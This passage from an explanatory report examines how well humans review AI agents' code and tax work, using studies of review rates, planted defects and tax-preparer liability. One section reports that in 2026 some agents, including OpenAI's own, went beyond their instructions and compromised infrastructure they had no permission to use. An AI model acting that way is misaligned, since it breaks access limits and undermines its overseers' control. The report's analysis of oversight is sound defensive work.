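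Supervision also starts before the agent begins work. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described planning the work with the agent and listing commands it may not run, as well as monitoring it in real time.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on whether review keeps up with AI-written code comes from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

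| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI may not have caused all of that increase, because developers chose when to adopt it and how much to use it. After allowing for company-wide changes in each month, He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.46 times to AI at April 2026 levels of use.

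The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. If the shares in the table apply to the same periods as the volume, people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

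The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower harm such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. Many of the earlier human reviews may also have caught little, so the company may have lost less than the table suggests. But a team can only undo or fix a faulty change after someone notices the fault, so counts of reversals and bug fixes can miss the errors that weaker review lets through.

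Public projects show a less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI-related code on GitHub, where someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a small number of very active people cause it. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were common, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

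Handing review to AI doesn't remove the human work either. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI-written review comments are valid. Developers who used AI for review didn't report less trouble with review volume than those who didn't. The interviews suggest that people adopt AI review because they have too many pull requests, so this result doesn't mean the tools are useless.

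### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes its tests

Revert rates measure how often a company undoes code changes it had already accepted. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. Nearly all had passed SWE-bench's hidden tests.

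The maintainers would have merged between a third and a half of the AI changes that passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged 68% of those. METR therefore treats 68% as the highest score one could expect. After this adjustment, the maintainers still would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

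Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported bug, and these failures matter more to a client.

The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the change after the first review, so METR doesn't claim that agents are unable to meet the maintainers' standard. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models probably do better. Maintainers also rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, so a rejection doesn't prove that the work is bad.

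### How often reviewers miss errors

Neither study shows how often reviewers accept work that is wrong, because nobody knew in advance where all the errors were. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) solved this by planting errors in the agent's code. In the study, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect, an error that passed those checks, in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

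In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the problem, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The table shows how far participants got with the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
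|---|---:|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something the task's requirements made risky | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. They handed over the other 43 (61%) unfixed. The earlier cost example assumed that a reviewer misses 20%.

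Most participants checked something, but often not the part that was wrong. Many reran the example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, they misread the evidence in front of them. Participants were usually confident even when they failed, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. That doesn't prove that more time helps, because finding and repairing a defect also takes time.

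Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they fixed. An agent therefore lets people produce work they can't judge, and practice with the agent alone may not teach them to judge it.

These rates won't carry over directly to professional work. The participants had nothing to lose, and one said he would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The chance of fixing a defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different choice of tasks would have given a different average. On the other hand, four of every six tasks contained an error, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be of a good agent.

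There seems to be no comparable experiment with accountants. The closest evidence comes from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), for which auditors compared agents' workpapers with reference versions. Among other faults, the agents tended to fill in items they should have left open. When asked to check transactions from after the year's end without the records for that period, an agent might document transactions from the current year instead. Someone reviewing a real client's return has no reference version, so they are more likely to miss a page that was filled in wrongly than one left blank.

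A firm could measure its own reviewers by planting errors in drafts. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used a similar method for science, inserting 36 errors into an agent-written paper and giving every reviewer the same version and an hour to find them. An accounting firm could change a few W-2 amounts or filing statuses in draft tax returns, record how many the reviewers find, and correct any they miss before the returns reach clients.

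### Why more reliable agents can get weaker review

An accountant who finds an error in every third one of an AI agent's drafts has good reason to keep looking. If the agent improves until only one draft in fifty is wrong, she may review a whole season's returns and find a single mistake. Since the 1980s, psychologists studying other automated systems have found that people monitor a reliable machine less closely and lose practice at the work they would need to take over.

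The share of clients who get a wrong result is the agent's error rate times the share of errors the reviewer misses. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer misses 20% of its errors, 2% of clients get a wrong result. Suppose a better agent is wrong only 4% of the time, but the reviewer now misses 60% of its errors. Then 2.4% of clients get a wrong result, even though the agent's error rate has fallen by more than half.

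Dissanayake and colleagues found some sign that a single success was enough to make people less careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. In their interviews, one regular user of AI described examining its work at first and then deciding to "offload this" once it was clearly doing a good job.

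Checking less can be reasonable, however. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time, a $50 review that catches 80% of errors is worthwhile only when catching an error saves more than $6,250. Dissanayake and colleagues also argue against exhaustive review because it would defeat the purpose of delegation. They think people need help noticing when a passed check is weak evidence. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after they had seen which of their earlier solutions had failed. Some of this improvement may come from learning about the tasks, but it suggests that feedback can improve review.

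At the company in He and colleagues' study, reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes, but they also had twice as many to review. Overload could explain the decline even if their trust didn't grow.

Making review compulsory may not help much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), a proposal for how accountants should work with AI, warns that mandatory verification can become a formality. For example, if a firm requires a signature on every draft, people may sign drafts they haven't read.

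### What different checks catch on a tax return

How much a review catches also depends on what the reviewer compares the work with. Suppose an agent prepares a tax return for a divorced father and makes two errors. It misreads $8,000 as $3,000 on a poorly scanned K-1 from his partnership. It also gives him head-of-household status, which lowers his tax, although his daughter lived with her mother for most of the year.

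| Check | Misread K-1 | Wrong filing status |
|---|---|---|
| Read the finished return | Caught only by comparison with the K-1 | Caught only if the reviewer knows or asks where the child lived |
| Checkpoint before calculation | Caught if the accountant compares each amount with its document | Caught if the accountant confirms the status with the client |
| Approval before filing | Depends on what the approver checks | Depends on what the approver checks |
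| Review of a sample of returns | Caught only if this return is in the sample | Same, but repeated mistakes are easier to find |
| Recalculation from the agent's entries | Missed | Missed |
| Recalculation from the documents | Usually caught | Missed |
| Second attempt by the agent | Caught if the two readings differ | Missed if both attempts assume the same thing |

The K-1 error is the easier one to catch because a document contradicts it. The partnership also sends a copy of the K-1 to the IRS, which may notice the difference later. No form in the father's file shows where his daughter slept, so even a perfect comparison of the return with the documents would miss the wrong status.

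A checkpoint is most useful for facts like this. Before calculating anything, the agent can list the filing status, the reason for it and any information that is still missing, and the accountant can settle these points with the client in a few minutes. A list of open items also counters the habit auditors saw in FinancialAuditBench. But every checkpoint pauses the work until a person responds, and too many remove the benefit of delegating hours of work.

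Reviewing a sample of an agent's work is better at catching recurring errors than isolated ones. Suppose an accountant fully reviews 10 of 50 returns, chosen at random. If only one return has an error, the sample has a 20% chance of including it. If the agent makes the same filing-status mistake on five returns, the chance of including at least one rises to 69%, and the accountant can then look for the others. Sampling can show whether an agent is good enough for a type of return, but it gives little protection to a client whose return is unusual, such as the only one with an unusual K-1.

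As the wrong W-2 entry showed earlier, a recalculation is independent only if it starts from something the agent didn't produce. Second attempts, and software that chooses among attempts, also fail to provide an independent check when every attempt relies on the same scan or assumption.

Requiring approval before an irreversible act mainly limits the damage from errors. An error in a draft takes a few minutes to correct, whereas one in a filed tax return requires an amended return and perhaps a letter to the IRS. A firm should require approval for only a few acts, such as filing, paying and writing to the client. Willison, who writes about AI tools, argues that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't prevent unsafe actions. He prefers a Claude Code setting that asks for approval less often, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the unsafe actions.

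It would be reasonable to review the father's return by setting a checkpoint on facts and status, comparing every entry with its document, and giving one approval before filing. Reading the finished return from top to bottom, the most familiar kind of review, adds the least for these two errors.

### Agents that act outside their instructions

Every check in the table concerns the return itself, so none would show what else the agent did while working on it, such as sending a client's papers to an outside service. In 2026, some agents working without supervision did go beyond their instructions and entered systems they had no permission to use.

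OpenAI found in July that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and extended monitoring to more of its systems. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

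When OpenAI further restricted work with its strongest models in August, those models' share of computing time fell sharply. Researchers made up for about 85% of the decline by using other models. Limits on one agent can just move the work to another, so a firm needs rules that cover every agent its staff can use.

An ordinary client can't monitor agents the way a laboratory can, but it can limit what they can access. An agent that prepares tax returns for an accountant needs to read the taxpayer's documents and write a draft. If it has no password for the filing system and no access to other taxpayers' folders, the accountant doesn't have to watch for misuse of either.

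### Who answers for a wrong return

Taxpayers are primarily responsible for their own returns. Anyone who files Form 1040 signs it under penalties of perjury and declares that, to the best of their knowledge, it is true, correct and complete. If a Schedule K-1 is misread, the taxpayer owes the missing tax, with interest, whether the mistake was their own, an accountant's or an AI agent's. If they used a chatbot and filed the return themselves, no paid preparer shares the responsibility.

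A paid preparer faces a separate penalty under section 6694 of the Internal Revenue Code when a return understates the tax because of a position without adequate legal support. The penalty is $1,000 or half the preparer's fee for the work, whichever is greater. For wilful or reckless conduct, it rises to $5,000 or three quarters of the fee, whichever is greater. A preparer can avoid the lower penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith. One factor under Treasury regulations is whether the preparer's office normally uses a system of checklists and review procedures that makes such errors rare.

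Section 6695(g), which covers the father's filing status, requires due diligence when a preparer claims head-of-household status or certain credits, including the child tax credit and the earned income credit. The preparer must ask further questions if the client's information looks wrong or incomplete, and keep a record of the answers. The penalty is $500 for each failure, before adjustment for inflation, and one return can involve several failures. An accountant who accepts the agent's choice of status without asking where the child lived risks this penalty, even if the agent explained its choice well.

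Many tax professionals also have to follow Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for practice before the IRS. Larry's Tax Law's *The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility Weighs In* lists lawyers, certified public accountants and enrolled agents (tax specialists with an IRS licence) among those covered. The IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026) distinguishes practice before the IRS from preparing returns. Circular 230 generally doesn't cover preparers who have no professional licence and only fill in returns, but they are still subject to the penalties in the tax code.

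In June 2026 the IRS office that enforces Circular 230 issued its first guidance on AI. The guidance created no new duties: tax practitioners who use AI are still fully responsible for errors in their work, and must still protect client data and charge reasonable fees, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use*. WICPA's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* (2026) quotes the office as saying that final decisions "must always rest with qualified professionals". The office also recommends that firms pass the savings from AI on to clients, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Circular 230 AI guidance explained*.

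That recommendation could discourage careful review if a firm lowers its fee to reflect all the time the agent saves. An agent may reduce three hours of preparation to ten minutes, but the accountant still has to compare the K-1 with the return and ask where the daughter lived, and the fee has to cover that time.
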